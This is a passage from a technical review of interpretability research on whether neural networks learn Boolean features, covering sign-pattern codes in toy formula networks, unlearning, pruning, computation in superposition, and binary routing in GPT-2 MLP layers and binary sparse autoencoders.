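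This is easier than in a language model for two reasons. First, the experimenters know C₀. W₁ alone doesn't determine it, and a wrong guess would produce a different table of weights with no sign of the error. Second, the embeddings are square. They mix the variables but have as many dimensions as there are variables, so the variables are not in superposition. With more variables than dimensions, C₀ would have no inverse, and the network could no longer give every variable whatever weight the task required. Bebchuk and Shavit suggest that the output directions of a sparse autoencoder could replace C₀ in such a network.

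### Clauses of four variables

In their larger experiments, Adler and colleagues switched to four-variable AND clauses. The networks had 32 inputs and 16 to 64 hidden neurons, and the formulas had 2 to 64 clauses. Most of the counts come from networks with a Hadamard embedding, so those counts describe the signs in W₁C₀.

A clause's four weights on a neuron can have 16 combinations of signs. In a random matrix where each sign is equally likely, all four are positive 6.25 percent of the time, and exactly one is positive 25 percent of the time. In the trained networks, two patterns act as codes. A clause tends to have four positive weights on neurons with a positive weight to the output, and one positive and three negative weights on neurons with a negative weight to the output.

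The second pattern extends the negative witness to four variables. With weights of 1, −1, −1 and −1, the neuron activates if only the first variable is on, which counts against the formula. If all four are on, they contribute −2, which also cancels stray signals from two variables of other clauses. The neuron is less useful when a clause fails with three of its four variables on. The total is then −1 or −3, so the neuron stays silent, and only the biases of the positive witnesses distinguish three active variables from four.

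In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 8 neurons on 8 clauses of this kind, with 32 variables that each appeared once. The network was right on 78.7 percent of test inputs. They found clear codes for four of the clauses, but the structure for the other four was weak or diffuse. Clear codes for all eight appeared only when they spread the weights over more neurons. They also credit Adler and colleagues with showing that the emergence of codes during training closely tracks improvements in performance.

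The number of codes is not always so closely related to accuracy. In one comparison by Bebchuk and Shavit, a layer of 16 neurons had 46 codes on average and 70.7 percent accuracy, while a layer of 32 neurons with the same number of nonzero weights, placed at random, had 98 codes and 73.6 percent accuracy. Trained networks also contain patterns outside the two main families, such as two positive and two negative weights. Bebchuk and Shavit do not regard all of these as by-products of the main codes, and the role of these other patterns is still unclear.

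### How many clauses fit

As Adler and colleagues added clauses, each clause had fewer neurons on which all four of its weights were positive. Errors appeared once there were as many clauses as neurons, when each clause had about two such neurons left.

They estimate the count as jℓ/(16k), for j neurons, ℓ inputs and k clauses. One can get this figure by counting weights:

1. The table of weights has jℓ entries.
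2. If half the neurons are positive witnesses, jℓ/2 of the entries belong to them.
3. If half of those entries are positive, jℓ/4 are available for all-positive patterns.
4. Each pattern uses four entries, so there is room for jℓ/16 patterns.
5. Shared among k clauses, this comes to jℓ/(16k) for each.

For j = ℓ = k = 32, 256 of the table's 1,024 entries are positive and belong to positive witnesses, enough for 64 patterns, or two per clause. This matches the count at which errors appeared. The same calculation also gives two patterns per clause for the network of Kong and colleagues, which has 8 neurons, 32 inputs and 8 clauses. Half of that network's clauses had no clear code, so clauses can evidently differ widely even when the average is two.

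At the point where errors begin, the number of patterns is by itself weak evidence that training arranged them. A random matrix of signs has on average j/16 all-positive patterns per clause, which for 32 neurons is also two, or one if only the half of the neurons that are positive witnesses are counted. The estimate also isn't a strict maximum. With 32 clauses of four variables and only 32 inputs, each variable belongs to four clauses on average, so a single positive weight can count towards several patterns.

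Larger networks offer a better test because the estimate and the simple rule of one clause per neuron lead to different predictions there. If the numbers of neurons, inputs and clauses all equal n, the estimate is n/16 patterns per clause, which is 2 for n = 32, 8 for n = 128 and 16 for n = 256. Errors should therefore become rarer as the network grows, even with one clause for every neuron. Bebchuk and Shavit found accuracy close to its ceiling at 128 neurons, and more clearly at 256, even with as many clauses as neurons and after removing half or three quarters of the first-layer weights. Their standard design has as many inputs as neurons, so the result fits the estimate. The limit of one clause per neuron seems to apply to networks with about 32 neurons, but not in general.

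Requiring at least two patterns per clause gives k ≤ jℓ/32, or at most one clause for every 32 weights. The number of features then grows with the number of weights, as in Adler and Shavit's theory, though their bound also has a logarithmic factor. In *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*, the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Adler and colleagues say that feature channel coding makes it possible to "exactly quantify" the relationship between a network's size and its capacity. "Exactly" seems too strong for a formula that rests on two assumed halves and on a minimum of two patterns per clause observed in small networks.

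### A vision task and several outputs

A method that looks for logical codes has an easy time with networks trained on logical formulas. Adler and colleagues therefore also trained a network on a one-dimensional vision task. They read the codes from its weights, used the codes alone to predict the answers, and compared the errors with those of the network itself:

| | False positives | False negatives |
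|---|---|---|
| Decoding from the codes | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| The network | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The codes get more than nine in ten answers right, so they capture a large part of what the network learned. But they produce about ten times as many false positives as the network and more than four times as many false negatives, so the decoding must leave out something that matters. The sizes of the weights are an obvious candidate, since a sign-based code treats a weight of 0.2 and a weight of 2 alike. If the sizes do explain the difference, the codes fall well short of a complete description of the computation.

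Accuracy also fell when Adler and colleagues went from networks with two outputs to networks with four. Additional outputs make it harder to divide neurons into positive and negative witnesses, because each neuron has a separate weight to every output and can be a positive witness for one and a negative witness for another. Going from two outputs to four raises the number of possible sign combinations from 4 to 16. A network with 16 neurons would then have only one neuron for each combination, which may partly explain the drop in accuracy. An MLP layer in a language model writes to hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so sorting its neurons by the signs of their output weights would put almost every neuron in a separate group.

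### A code can outlast the computation

If codes reveal what a network computes, a clause's code should disappear when the network stops detecting the clause. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), using methods for removing knowledge from trained models. They trained small networks on formulas made of ANDs and tried to erase one clause while preserving the others. They tuned each method so that, in a reference setting, the network no longer recognised any input that made the target clause true.

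The experiments used three methods to try to remove a target clause from a trained network. Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the loss on examples of the target clause. The task-vector method trains the network further on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the original, using only data without the target clause.

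Kodama and colleagues then compared the clause's weights before and after, using cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. They also trained the altered networks again, for up to 60 passes through the data, and recorded how long the networks took to recognise 80 percent of the inputs that satisfy the erased clause:

| Method | Distance, positive neurons | Distance, negative neurons | Median passes, training on the erased clause | Median passes, training on other clauses only |
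|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 | 7 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 | 17 | no run recovered |

After gradient ascent, the clause's weights pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before. Someone reading the signs would wrongly conclude that the network still detects the clause. A soft AND depends on its threshold, and a small change in the weights or biases can keep the total below that threshold without reversing any sign. Cosine distance also ignores the overall size of the weights, so it would miss a uniform reduction.

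After gradient ascent, training on other clauses restored detection in nearly half the runs, even though the erased clause was absent from the data. Kodama and colleagues found that the weights moved almost entirely along the line of the original erasure during this later training, whereas random drift would have had a large component in other directions. The surviving code therefore still marked something that the network could easily compute again. To show that the network computes it now, one has to run the network or check the biases and output weights precisely enough to know whether the total crosses the threshold.

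### The same formula with different codes

Bebchuk and Shavit asked whether a network's codes have to be in particular places. They used the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that does about as well as the whole when reset to its original random weights and trained alone. In their small networks, they could see what such a subnetwork preserves.

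The main example starts with a trained network that is right 97.8 percent of the time. Keeping the largest quarter of its first-layer weights and setting the rest to zero reduced accuracy to 72.5 percent. Resetting the surviving weights to their values before training then raised accuracy to 85.6 percent. Removing weights changes the entire table W₁C₀, because each weight in W₁ multiplies a mixture of all the variables, and in this case the change created many codes. Retraining the surviving weights brought accuracy to 96.3 percent, with codes very different from those of the original network.

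The pruned network started from the same random weights as the original, so neuron 5 in one corresponds to neuron 5 in the other. The difference between their codes therefore can't come from renumbering the hidden neurons, which can change the codes without changing what a network computes.

A larger comparison shows how much of the code survives. Bebchuk and Shavit count a code as present when all four weights have the required signs and are large enough to clear a fixed margin. They trained networks with 32 neurons and 16 inputs, removed half the first-layer weights, and averaged over five random starts and three embeddings:

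| Network | Accuracy | Original codes found on the same neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 77.1% | (reference) |
| Half the weights, chosen using the trained network | 76.7% | 53% |
| Half the weights, chosen at random | 73.6% | 20% |

The network in the middle row is nearly as accurate as the full one but reproduces only about half of its codes on their original neurons. Some of the missing codes had moved to other neurons. In one example, a neuron would have had to carry all-positive patterns for four clauses, and training moved one of them to a less crowded neuron. When Bebchuk and Shavit looked for the same sign pattern for the same clause on any neuron, they found considerably more of the original codes.

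The random starting weights strongly influence where codes end up. In the networks pruned with the help of a trained network, 69 percent of the places that eventually held a code were at most one wrong sign away from it before retraining, compared with 37 percent of all places. Crowding also matters, since many promising places on heavily used neurons never became codes. A different random start would presumably favour different places and so produce a different set of codes for the same formula.

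This limits what we can learn by comparing codes between networks. A clause whose code is missing from one set of neurons may have a code elsewhere, so we have to compare the clauses that the codes represent. We also can't check a decoding simply by retraining the network and seeing whether the same neurons carry the same clause.

Preserving the original weights on the variables can still help a pruned network. Kong, Adler and Shavit (2026), in *The Feature-Space Alignment Hypothesis for Neural Network Sparsity*, found that accuracy under ordinary pruning collapses at about the point where those weights diverge from the ones in the full network. When they chose sparse weights to preserve the original ones, the same amount of retraining restored performance at levels of pruning where the ordinary method fails. A pruned network can therefore keep the computation by keeping the old codes, or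 by building new ones if enough weights remain.

### What the designs assume

In all the experiments on formulas, the researchers chose the variables. They knew that each one was Boolean and which column of W₁ or W₁C₀ belonged to it. The first of the three conditions for a Boolean feature, that its values lie at two levels, therefore holds for the inputs by construction, and the experiments can't provide evidence for that condition.

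The researchers mostly knew the task as well. Column matching can find unknown pairs of variables, but for four-variable clauses the researchers started from the list of clauses and counted how often each sign pattern occurred in the corresponding columns. Checking a known formula against the weights is much easier than finding an unknown one. There are 35,960 ways to choose four of 32 variables, and in a random matrix of signs with 32 neurons, an average of two neurons would have all-positive signs for each choice. A search through all the choices would therefore find many meaningless patterns.

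The formulas are also unusually simple. They are ORs of ANDs without negations, the clauses of a formula all have the same length, and in many of the experiments no variable appears twice. Negations would make the signs harder to interpret, because the code for A AND NOT B in a positive witness has the same first-layer signs as a negative witness for A AND B.

Finally, the networks have one hidden layer, whose inputs are the variables or a known mixture of them and whose output is the answer. In a deeper network, the second hidden layer would take the first layer's codes as input, so one would have to decode the first layer before interpreting the columns of the second. Bebchuk and Shavit expect a looser version of their account to hold in other architectures, in which training strengthens some of the rough patterns already in the random starting weights, but they do not claim that the two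 sign patterns will survive unchanged.

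## Whether training produces more Boolean features than neurons

Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer can compute more logical features than it has neurons, as did Adler and Shavit. Their proofs don't show that gradient descent finds such solutions, and in the smallest networks trained to learn formulas, errors began at about one clause per neuron. In 2026 researchers trained a network that computes twice as many functions as it has neurons, but those functions are graded rather than Boolean, and training produces this solution only under certain loss functions.

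### A task with twice as many functions as neurons

In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a toy task called compressed computation. The input has 100 features, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons has to compute ReLU(x) for every feature, and a residual connection adds x. The obvious solution computes 50 of the functions exactly and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower mean squared error than that solution, so it seemed to compute more than 50 functions.

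*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network stored its inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions and read them back along the same directions. These directions interfered with each other, so a little of each feature leaked into the outputs for the others. The layer therefore had to compute ReLU(x) plus a correction for the leak, and this correction is a weighted mixture of the other inputs. Because the mixture is linear, fifty neurons can make much of the correction without computing any extra ReLUs.

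The deciding test was to change the size of the mixture. The network's advantage grew as the mixture got larger and disappeared when there was no mixture. Bhagat and colleagues also continued training a network without the mixture it had been trained with, and its error immediately rose to the level of the obvious solution or higher. The mixture therefore does more than help training get started.

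### Changing the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, kept the 100 features and 50 neurons but removed the residual connection. Each feature was nonzero with probability 0.02, so two were active on average. Under mean squared error, the network still computed half the features and ignored the others. Under L⁴ loss, the mean fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Computing half the features and ignoring the others would give about 28 times the L⁴ loss of this network, or 26 times if a constant may be added to the ignored outputs. Errors were spread just as evenly across the features for every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8.

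A simple case shows why the exponent matters. Suppose one feature is on with a value of 1. A network that ignores half the features makes an error of 1 half the time, so its average loss is 0.5 whether errors are squared or raised to the fourth power. A network that shares its neurons might instead make an error of 0.1 on all 100 outputs. Its squared errors add up to 1, twice the first network's loss, but their fourth powers add up to 0.01, a fiftieth of the first network's loss.

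If only one feature is on at a time, no choice of weights for these 50 neurons can bring the squared error below 0.5. The 100 possible outputs span at most 50 dimensions, while the targets are 100 vectors at right angles to each other, so at least half of the targets' total squared length remains as error. So when inputs are very sparse, sharing neurons among features does little to reduce squared error on this task.

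### A binary code for graded values

The input weights of the L⁴ network fall into two clear groups, large positive ones near 0.34 and small negative ones near −0.02. Each feature has large weights on five to seven neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. To check that the codewords identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature onto the codeword neurons of a second feature. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the one for the second feature.

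They also replaced the trained weights with a hand-built version that has only three adjustable numbers: the weight on the codeword, the weight off it, and the scale of the output weights. With the trained network's own codewords, the loss was 1.13 times the trained network's. With the best hand-designed code, which gives every feature five neurons and keeps the overlaps between codewords small, the loss was 1.12 times the trained network's. Without the step that reduces overlaps, the same kind of code gave a loss 1.67 times as high as the trained network's. The choice of neurons for each feature seems to matter much less than how the codewords overlap.

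The features are not Boolean, even though the code is binary. A codeword determines which output responds, while the size of the activations determines how strongly it responds. When one feature is active, its output rises in proportion to the input, with a slope of about 0.81, compared with 1 for an exact ReLU. The features therefore fail the threshold test, because later layers would receive a different value for each input strength.

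In *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026), Alex Gibson trains a network that comes closer to Boolean features. The network must identify a few active items and give them equal outputs, whatever their strengths in the input. It again has a binary code, and it behaves much like a Bloom filter, a data structure that gives each item a random set of positions in a shared list and counts an item as present if all of its positions are marked. This check is an AND over the positions. Gibson doesn't yet have a complete explanation of how the network works, and warns that a toy network provides little direct evidence about larger models.

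A network can also compute more functions than it has neurons without any superposition. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* describes a network trained to memorise pairs of names, which used the predicted superposition mechanism only in part. Some of its neurons used another encoding, which in its purest form lets two neurons memorise any number of pairs. For example, both names in a pair can be given the same number, unique to that pair. If a and b are the numbers of the two input names, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) is zero only when the names belong together. This encoding relies on graded values, so even a very high count of functions per neuron isn't evidence for Boolean features.

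### What training adds to a random code

Networks trained on graded inputs can still be tested on Boolean ones. Borobia and colleagues did this in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, as part of an experiment on 400 small networks. They gave the networks twice as many features as neurons and trained them on graded inputs. They then set the active features to 1 and calculated how many could be on before some feature became unreadable by any weighted sum and threshold. A score of 4.49 means that every feature is readable with up to four on, but at least one is not with five on.

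| Neurons | Trained with L⁴ loss | Trained with squared error | Untrained random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.49 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 1.00 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 1.01 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 10.51 | 1.07 | 8.91 |

Training with squared error makes the code far worse than a random one. Training with L⁴ loss improves on a random code, but the ratio between their scores falls from 1.42 at 50 neurons to 1.18 at 400. The wider networks may have needed more training, since all trained for the same number of steps. The scores are also for the worst feature on the worst combination of inputs, and they apply to the signals before the ReLU. Even so, most of what makes these features readable is already present with random weights.

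### A dense circuit for every AND

Computing the AND of every pair of inputs is a more direct test, because the inputs and outputs are both Boolean. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a network on this task with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs, and a second layer of trained weights read out the ANDs.

The construction by Hänni and colleagues connects each neuron to a small random subset of the inputs. In the trained network, every neuron read every input. Each neuron's weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no discernible pattern. For any two inputs A and B, there are therefore four kinds of neuron. With a bias of 0.05 and no other input on, they give these outputs:

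| A | B | Both weights 0.1 | A 0.1, B −0.25 | A −0.25, B 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outputs of the neurons that weight A and B equally, subtracting the outputs of those that weight them unequally, and multiplying the result by 4 gives exactly A AND B. Other active inputs add noise, which the second layer reduces by averaging over many neurons. Newgas found this design at nearly every width, even when there were enough neurons for each pair to have its own.

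Newgas estimates that, when s of the m inputs are on and there are d neurons, the variance of the error is proportional to s²/d for the dense circuit and s/(√d log² m) for the sparse construction. The dense circuit should be more accurate when s is well below √d/log² m. This doesn't explain the result at the size of the experiment, where √d/log² m is only about 1.5. The "sparse" construction also isn't sparse at that size, since its formula connects each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs. A simpler explanation, which Newgas also gives, is that training penalised large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many small ones.

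Much of what the network learned was probably the read-out. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the second, a similar pattern of read-out weights appeared, as the random-weight theorem of Hänni and colleagues would suggest. The two-valued weights lowered the error only by a constant factor. The second layer also had millions of weights, so parameters were not scarce in the experiment. Once ten or more inputs were on, training began to favour other solutions, especially in narrow layers. One of them output about 0.4 × (A + B), which adds the inputs without performing a logical operation.

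A search for small groups of neurons or a few strong connections would miss a dense circuit, because every neuron contributes to every AND. Matching columns of first-layer weights would also fail, because any two inputs both have positive weights on about 56 percent of the neurons, whether or not a later layer uses their AND. Finding out which ANDs a network uses would require looking at the later weights.

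Codes are not always dense. The L⁴ network uses about a tenth of its neurons for each feature, and the formula-learning networks, which needed only particular clauses, developed codes for those clauses. A search in an unfamiliar network should therefore allow for both dense and sparse codes.

### Spreading the same weights over more neurons

If crowding causes errors, then giving the features more neurons should help even when the number of weights stays the same. Kong and colleagues tested this with a method they call fixed parameter expansion:

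1. Train a network until it is close to its best accuracy.
2. Replace each neuron with two or more copies, and divide its inputs among them so that each copy reads different inputs.
3. Copy the output weights, then remove the smallest weights until the network has as many nonzero weights as before.
4. Continue training.

They applied it to the network with eight neurons and eight four-variable clauses, splitting each neuron in two. Accuracy rose from 78.7 percent to 99.4 percent when the variables of each clause stayed together, and to 88.7 percent when the split was random. The original network received the same additional training.

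The large gain from random splits is surprising. If each copy reads a random half of the 32 variables, all four variables of a given clause fall in the same half in only about one of every ten splits. Roughly four in ten clauses then have no neuron that reads all four of their variables, so the gain can't come only from giving each clause a clean AND neuron.

The two kinds of split also reduced interference by similar amounts. In separate runs with the same number of variables and neurons, Kong and colleagues measured capacity, which is higher when features overlap less. Total capacity rose from 3.9 to 7.0 with clause-aware splits and to 6.8 with random ones, so lower interference by this measure doesn't show that the network has separated the right features.

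### The results on images

Kong and colleagues then applied the method to image classifiers. Some received embeddings from CLIP, a pretrained model that turns images into vectors, and others learned their own image features. Since nobody knows the true features of these images, the researchers estimated groups of related inputs from the first-layer weights and compared splits based on these groups with random splits:

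| Task | Neurons before splitting | Original accuracy | Estimated groups | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, raw images | 3 | 63.5% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-100, CLIP | 3 | 38.5% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| ImageNet-100, CLIP | 16 | 88.6% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-100, learned features | 8 | 14.1% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
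| CIFAR-100, learned features | 128 | 59.7% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

For a five-layer classifier on the full 1,000-class ImageNet task, random splits raised accuracy only from 13.0 to 13.9 percent with six neurons per layer, and from 46.9 to 47.0 percent with sixteen.

The gains are largest in narrow layers, as expected if splitting reduces interference, and they grow with the number of classes. With ten neurons on CIFAR-100, random splitting added 0.8 points for 40 classes and 5.9 points for 100. But both patterns could also occur without any interference between features. A layer of four neurons can pass only four numbers to the output, which is very few for distinguishing 100 classes, and splitting the neurons lets the layer pass more.

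A control experiment partly separates the two explanations. Kong and colleagues gave the copied neurons the same number of weights but let their inputs overlap. With eight original neurons on the CLIP version of CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 57.8 to 64.8 percent, compared with 65.8 percent for fixed parameter expansion, which keeps the inputs separate. So most of the gain at that width doesn't require separate inputs. With 32 neurons, overlapping inputs lowered accuracy from 76.4 to 76.0 percent, while separate inputs raised it to 77.1 percent. Kong and colleagues conclude that separating the inputs is what matters, but that conclusion fits the small gains in wider layers better than the large gains in narrow ones.

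Estimated groups did no better than random splits on most of the image tasks. The main exception was a classifier that learned its own features and had a larger embedding. With eight neurons, estimated groups reached 42.3 percent accuracy and random splits reached 14.9 percent, but the original network had failed to train, with accuracy at the chance level of 1.0 percent. Kong and colleagues suspect that their groups missed the true features of the images.

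The usual tie between the two kinds of split isn't evidence for or against the image features being Boolean. Knowing the clauses helped a lot on the formula, but the same tie appears on Boolean formulas when the network first mixes the variables through a learned embedding. With eight neurons and eight clauses, both kinds of split raised accuracy from 80.2 to 85.7 percent.

The gains in accuracy don't show whether the features are Boolean either. Graded features that share a neuron interfere with each other just as Boolean ones do, and the L⁴ network shows that training can make graded features share neurons. Kong and colleagues did not measure whether the features in their image classifiers take two values, act through a threshold or combine by logical rules.

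## What is lost when a language model's activations are reduced to on or off

If a language model's features take only two values, replacing each feature's strength with on or off should lose almost nothing. Researchers have tried this with single neurons, sparse autoencoder features, and models retrained to pass discrete codes between layers. On-or-off values are often enough to answer a yes-or-no question about an activation, but they do worse at reconstructing the activation or preserving the model's predictions.

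### Seven neurons that are usually on

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) argues that the MLP layers of GPT-2 Small perform "binary routing of continuous signals". On this view, which neurons are on determines whether a token (a word or piece of a word) needs nonlinear processing, and how strongly they activate determines how much it gets. The model has 124 million parameters and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. The neurons use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and almost equal to the input for strongly positive ones.

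Balogh sorted 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in three steps:

1. Record the vector that enters the MLP layer and the vector that leaves it.
2. Find the linear function that best predicts the second vector from the first.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual output. The length of the remainder measures how much nonlinear processing the token received.

A neuron counts as on if its output is above 0.1. In the last layer, seven neurons were each on for 75 to 99 percent of the most linear quarter of tokens, but for 16 to 26 percent of the most nonlinear twentieth. Neuron 2123 was on for 0.4 percent of the first group and 80.7 percent of the second.

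Balogh then grouped the tokens by how many of the seven neurons were on, and set the layer's whole MLP output to zero for one group at a time. The last column gives the resulting rise in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

| Of the seven, number on | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Average length of MLP output | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
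| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 10.1% |

The steady trend looks more like evidence against a switch between two regimes, though Balogh treats it as evidence for one. A switch would produce two groups of tokens with a jump between them. Here, the output length and the harm from removal both change gradually, and 72 percent of tokens fall between none and all seven. The removal also deleted the linear part of the MLP's output, so the measured harm doesn't isolate the effect of losing the nonlinear processing that the neurons are supposed to control.

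Only neuron 2123 changes at all abruptly, and it isn't the switch either. Setting only this neuron to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1 percent, and so did forcing it on for tokens where the other seven neurons were on. Balogh accepts that the neuron reflects what the layer is doing but doesn't cause it.

### How exclusive the neurons are

The study reports that neuron 2123 is 93 to 98 percent "mutually exclusive" with each of the seven others, and describes this as a hard IF/ELSE in the weights. The measure is

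exclusivity = 1 − (tokens with both neurons on) / (tokens with at least one on).

Neuron 2123 is on for 11.3 percent of the tokens, or about 56,500. Neuron 2, one of the seven, is on for 78.3 percent. Both are on for 18,259 tokens and at least one is on for 429,427, which gives an exclusivity of 95.7 percent. But 18,259 is about a third of 56,500, so the rule "if 2123 is on, then 2 is off" would be wrong about one time in three. The same rule applied to the other six neurons would be wrong between 15 and 40 percent of the time.

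The exclusivity measure is high because neuron 2123 is rarely on and neuron 2 is usually on. If the two were independent, they would be on together for about 44,200 tokens and their exclusivity would still be 89 percent. Even if neuron 2 were on whenever neuron 2123 was, the figure would be about 86 percent. The neurons are on together less often than they would be by chance, since neuron 2 is on for 84 percent of tokens when neuron 2123 is off and 32 percent when it is on. This is a strong statistical association, but it has far too many exceptions to be an IF/ELSE rule.

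One of Balogh's own controls supports the same conclusion. Balogh compared the eight neurons with 1,000 random sets, each made of seven neurons that were on more than half the time and one that was on 1 to 10 percent of the time. Exclusivity was higher in 220 of the random sets than in the real one. The real set's trend across the groups of tokens was far more distinctive. Neuron 2123's firing rate was 94.3 percentage points lower when all seven other neurons were on than when none were, while the largest drop in any random set was 53.5 points. This comparison still somewhat favors the real set, because its neurons were chosen from 3,072 as the ones whose firing changed most with nonlinearity, and the random sets had no such selection.

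A second control used GPT-2 Small with random, untrained weights. Neuron 2123 was on for about 78 percent of tokens however many of the seven were on, and the length of the output didn't vary. So the pattern comes from training, not from the shape of the GELU function alone. But an untrained network would be unlikely to show the same pattern at the same neuron numbers, whatever causes it in the trained one.

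The pattern also varies by layer, and layers 4 to 6 of the twelve (numbered from 0) showed nothing like it. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, Balogh tested only neurons with the same numbers as in the small model and found at most a weak trend. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, so this is weak evidence about whether larger models have equivalent neurons elsewhere. Balogh also suggests that sharp switching may result from having few neurons and may disappear in wider layers.

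### Yes-or-no questions and questions of degree

To measure what activation strengths add, Balogh made two predictions from eight neurons, using either their on-or-off values or their exact outputs. The eight include only one neuron from the group of seven and don't include neuron 2123.

| Prediction | On-or-off values | Exact outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the token among the most nonlinear 25 percent? | 79.2% correct | 78.8% correct |
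| How long is the MLP's output vector? | R² = 0.22 | R² = 0.36 |

R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. On the first task the two versions are practically tied, but neither does very well, since always answering "no" would be right 75 percent of the time and the eight neurons add only about four points. The tie also doesn't show that the exact outputs contain no more information. Anyone who has them can work out which neurons are on by applying a threshold, but the classifier couldn't do this because it only gave each output a fixed weight and added the results. Balogh had also picked the eight neurons for differences in how often they were on, which favours the on-or-off version.

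On the second task, the on-or-off values retain about three fifths of the exact outputs' predictive power. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* found the same contrast between classification and regression. A yes-or-no target leaves out differences of degree, so if on-or-off values predict it as well as exact outputs do, that is weak evidence that the network itself does not use those differences.

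Whether the neurons have two levels is a separate matter, and the study contains a partial answer. Balogh repeated the analysis with other thresholds to check that 0.1 was not a special choice:

| Threshold | Neuron 2123 above it | The seven neurons above it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13.1% | 79.2% |
| 0.1 | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| 1.0 | 6.2% | 23.4% |

If a neuron's activations clustered tightly around two levels, the share of tokens counted as on would be the same at every threshold between them. For neuron 2123, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 1.0 removes 45 percent of the tokens that counted as on. For the seven others it removes 69 percent, though some of that drop could come from averaging neurons whose "on" levels differ. As Balogh points out, the relationship between the neurons holds at each threshold, but their activation values are spread out.

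The study's other argument for discreteness is that polynomials fail to predict the nonlinear part of the output. On the most nonlinear tenth of tokens, fits of degree 2 to 7 never exceeded an R² of 0.06 in layer 9, and the best reached 0.26 in layer 11. This rules out some simple smooth functions but is weak evidence against more complicated ones. The fits used 50 input dimensions, and a cubic in 50 variables with all its product terms has 23,426 coefficients, while there were only about 7,000 tokens to fit. If the fits left out the product terms, they couldn't represent interactions between inputs. They would also fail on a layer that adds up thousands of graded neurons with different thresholds.

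The results support "binary routing" as a statistical description of one layer. Knowing which neurons are on helps predict how much nonlinear processing a token gets, and training produces that relationship. The results don't show that the neurons are two-valued or that the layer has a switch. The evidence is stronger for the "continuous signals" half of the phrase, and Balogh says explicitly that discarding the activation strengths loses information the layer uses.

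### Dictionaries whose features are 0 or 1

A two-valued feature may not show up in any single neuron, so sparse autoencoders offer a fairer test than individual neurons do. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can add each direction at varying strengths, while a binary one either adds it at a fixed strength or leaves it out. If the model's features are two-valued and both autoencoders find them, the binary one should reconstruct activations about as well as the ordinary one.

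*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* tests a design that applies a step function to every feature, making it either on or off. Training penalises reconstruction error, the total information (entropy) in these values, and any tendency of features to switch on together. The main comparisons with ordinary autoencoders use Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.2-3B, with four features for every dimension of the activation. One of the ordinary autoencoders is a top-k autoencoder, which keeps only the 15 strongest features for each input.

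To score a feature, a language model described what its most strongly activating tokens had in common, then judged whether new activating tokens fit the description. The score is the share that fit, and a feature counts as interpretable if its score is above zero:

| Activations | Reconstruction loss, top-k | Loss, binary | Interpretable features, top-k | Interpretable, binary | Mean score, top-k | Mean score, binary |
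|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2,614 | 2,249 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 2,389 | 3,370 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 2,540 | 3,882 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1,900 | 3,963 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 2,286 | 5,956 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

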